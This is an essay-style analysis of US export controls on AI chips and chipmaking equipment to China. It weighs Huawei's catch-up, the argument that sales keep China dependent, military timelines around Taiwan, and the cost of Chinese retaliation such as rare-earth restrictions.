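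Market share can mislead, because Huawei's would rise if Nvidia sold fewer chips, even if Huawei made no more. A better reason to think h is above zero is that a chipmaker learns from its customers. Epoch describes how Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Huawei has a lot to fix, since DeepSeek couldn't finish training a model on its chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

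The controls may therefore have sped up China's development of its own chips without giving Congress much reason to loosen them now. Chinese companies have learned that Washington can cut off their supply, and new H200 licenses won't change that. For today's decision, h should include only the growth that selling chips would still prevent, which is probably smaller than the total effect of the controls since 2022. But if Beijing also keeps companies from buying H200s, both m and h are small, and banning those sales would change little. The ban would mainly be insurance against a change of policy in Beijing.

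### Why equipment matters more if AGI is far off

Limits on chipmaking equipment can keep h near zero even when demand for Chinese chips is high, because Huawei can't serve extra customers without more factory capacity. The table shows how much this changes the crossover.

| | h = 0.02 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5 | 20 years | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| m = 2 | 35 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
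| m = 3 | 55 years | 11 years | 5.5 years |

If h is 0.2, a chip ban makes sense mainly for someone who expects a decisive event within a few years. If h is 0.02, the ban keeps China's computing power lower for at least two decades, so the date of AGI hardly affects whether to impose it. A case for chip controls that holds whenever AGI arrives therefore depends heavily on effective equipment controls.

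Epoch's estimates suggest that the export controls are working for now. SMIC can't obtain the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC's transistors will probably remain about half as dense as TSMC's. Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030, more than ten times as many as in 2028 but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

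The 2030 scenario shows that China could grow quickly under the present equipment controls, so h may not stay low. Huawei also plans to make up for its less advanced transistors by stacking layers of circuits. It is starting with smartphone chips in 2026 and plans to extend the method to its AI chips in 2030. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond those layers. Some gaps exist because allies have different rules. For one important step, the American company Lam Research needs a license to sell its machines to China, but Japan's Tokyo Electron doesn't. The MATCH Act is meant to close such gaps. Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), a letter from conservative groups, urged House leaders to include the act in the defense bill.

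The indigenization argument also applies to equipment, since a ban on foreign machines gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The Chinese company Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. But advanced lithography machines are much harder to copy than a chip design, and very few companies make them. The 1990s export controls on computers failed because ordinary shops sold the parts, but ordinary shops don't sell lithography machines.

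Limits on chipmaking equipment are less useful to someone who expects AGI very soon. A machine that China doesn't receive in 2027 would have taken time to install and might not have produced many chips until 2028 or later, whereas blocking a shipment of finished chips has an effect within months.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Lutnick made the best-known version of the dependence argument in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. According to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best* (2025), the aim was to stay a step ahead of what China could build so that China kept buying.

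David Sacks of the White House told The Daily Wire, in *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*, that in Silicon Valley's experience the company with the most developers and apps usually wins a technology race. He concluded that the United States should want everyone to build on its technology, though he would still withhold the newest chips from China. Nvidia's Huang says the restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

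The strongest version of this argument doesn't depend on a view about AGI. Chipmaking has enormous fixed costs, so a company that loses its best customers to Nvidia has less to spend on the next generation. Programmers who use Nvidia's software would have to rewrite much of their code to switch to another company's chips. And if China depended on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis over Taiwan, which wouldn't work if China made its own.

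The argument depends on Chinese buyers cooperating, and their government understood the plan because Lutnick had announced it on television. Chinese leaders called his remarks insulting, according to the second Tom's Hardware article. In December 2025 Sacks himself said China had figured out the strategy and was "rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence even if they go ahead. DeepSeek's experience supports this. It first trained its models on Nvidia's chips, but according to Kuai Keji it has also supported Huawei's since version 4.

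Huawei's chip shortage further weakens the argument that Nvidia's sales to China would hurt Huawei. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a customer who buys from Nvidia doesn't reduce Huawei's income, and China ends up with both companies' chips. Sales would hurt Huawei only once it had chips left over, or if the prospect of American competition discouraged investors from building factories now. That prospect could plausibly deter private investors, but it is less likely to deter a government that has supported the industry since 2014 and expects Washington to change its policy again.

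The threat of a cutoff works best if China relies on regular deliveries, but chips that have already arrived would keep working. If China had bought three million H200s before a crisis, it could use them throughout any war that followed.

### The largest possible lead

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the older "sliding scale" approach that had kept the United States "only a couple of generations ahead." He said that for foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

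The speech didn't mention AGI. Sullivan argued that computing contributes to many other fields, from military modernization to drug discovery, so a lead in chips helps in all of them. He also pointed to the restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. On this view, the United States doesn't have to know which use of computing will matter most in a future war, because a large lead would protect it in any case.

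The phrase "as possible" is the weakness, because every extra year of lead requires some sacrifice and the speech gave no way to decide when that sacrifice becomes too great. A sliding scale at least allowed sales once a chip was old enough. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) concludes that voluntary cooperation among allies would best protect American security and prosperity as the world divides into separate technology blocs. Cooperation matters especially for equipment limits, which don't work if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling.

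In Sullivan's later writing, how strict the controls should be depends more on how AI develops. According to Brookings, he and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy and China is racing toward it. But they left open whether AI will instead progress unevenly and whether China cares more about putting AI to use than about reaching the frontier, according to a summary of their article in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

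### The case for adoption over the frontier

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power mainly as general-purpose technologies spread through whole economies, and that being first to invent something mattered less. Germany led in advanced chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because it had many engineers who could put new machinery to work in ordinary factories.

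If AI follows the same pattern, factories, hospitals and armies will take decades to reorganize around it, so a six-month lead in the best model means little. Most of the stakes would then come after the crossover, unless h is very low. A government that accepted this view would put more effort into training engineers and helping companies adopt AI.

But adoption also takes chips, because every factory that uses a model needs computing power to run it. Asia Society reports that Zhipu had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers. A decades-long chip shortage could therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy more than it slowed the development of Chinese models.

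Huawei is in a better position to supply this market than to supply companies that train frontier models. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much processing speed per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. The two chips may be tied on memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for many uses of a finished model. Both comparisons assume that the 950DT costs $20,000, since Huawei hasn't published a price.

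*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* goes further and argues that cheap electricity can make up for bad chips. It says a chip that is a quarter as efficient is still worth using to run models if power costs less than a quarter as much. This underrates the price of the chip. A B300 running all year uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, or around $1,000 of electricity at 8 cents each. The chip costs about $40,000, so even free electricity would save only a tenth of its price over four years.

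### Could a few years' lead matter in a war?

Military planners rarely expect a lead to last forever. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, twelve years before China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, and few people would call that lead worthless just because it ended. A country with a temporary lead can use it to win a war fought during that time, or to deter the other side from starting one.

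A lead in AI models is much shorter than a lead in fighter aircraft. The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, and the controls might add as much as a year to that gap. A fighter stays in service for decades, while a company may replace a model within months. The American lead is useful only if the armed forces adopt a model before its Chinese equivalent appears. That is realistic for finding and repairing software flaws, but much less so for a system that takes five years to test and install on ships.

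The best-known deadline concerns Taiwan. The Pentagon's 2025 report said China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. This is a goal for readiness, not a decision to attack, but hawks reasonably see the late 2020s as dangerous.

New chip limits would have little time to make a difference before that date. Chips that Commerce blocked in early 2027 might otherwise have been running in a Chinese data center by the summer and have trained a model by the autumn. A PLA unit would then have had weeks to adopt it before the end of the year. Extra chips could help sooner by running more copies of existing models, especially for cyber operations. For most other uses, controls that Congress passes now would begin to matter in 2028 or later.

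Whether that is soon enough depends on how the risk of war is spread over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 2% a year for the next twenty years. About a third of the total risk then comes before the 5.5-year crossover and two-thirds after it, so a high h would count against the controls. If the chance is instead 4% a year before the crossover and 1% afterward, the proportions are reversed.

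A belief that the next few years are unusually dangerous can therefore support seeking a short-term lead, just as a belief in early AGI can. That belief is an ordinary military judgment, but the argument still depends on the danger coming soon. The case for chip limits is independent of timing only if h is low.

### Lost sales and Chinese retaliation

The controls cost American companies money regardless of when AGI arrives. When the administration stopped H20 sales in 2025, Nvidia said it could have sold $8 billion worth of the chips in a single quarter, according to Newsio. McGuire says China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Some of that money would have paid for research that helps keep American chips ahead.

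Strong demand elsewhere has made up for much of the loss. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% in November 2026 despite the restrictions. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, other buyers will take the chips that don't go to China. The cost would be much higher in a glut, when lost Chinese orders would be hard to replace, and a policy meant to last for decades has to allow for gluts.

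Chinese retaliation could affect the military balance directly. Critics say the chip controls provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths, according to Asia Society, which disagrees with the critics' overall case. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets for electric motors, aircraft and guided missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. If limits on H200s led to a shortage of magnets for American missiles, the harm to the United States could easily exceed the benefit of making a PLA laboratory use a slower chip. But Washington and Beijing have also fought over tariffs, so it is hard to say how much of the retaliation the chip controls caused.

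China's restrictions involve the same trade-off as America's. They hurt foreign manufacturers now, but they give other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, which weakens the threat over time. Until those refineries exist, Congress has to weigh the risk of a cutoff against the benefits of stricter chip controls.
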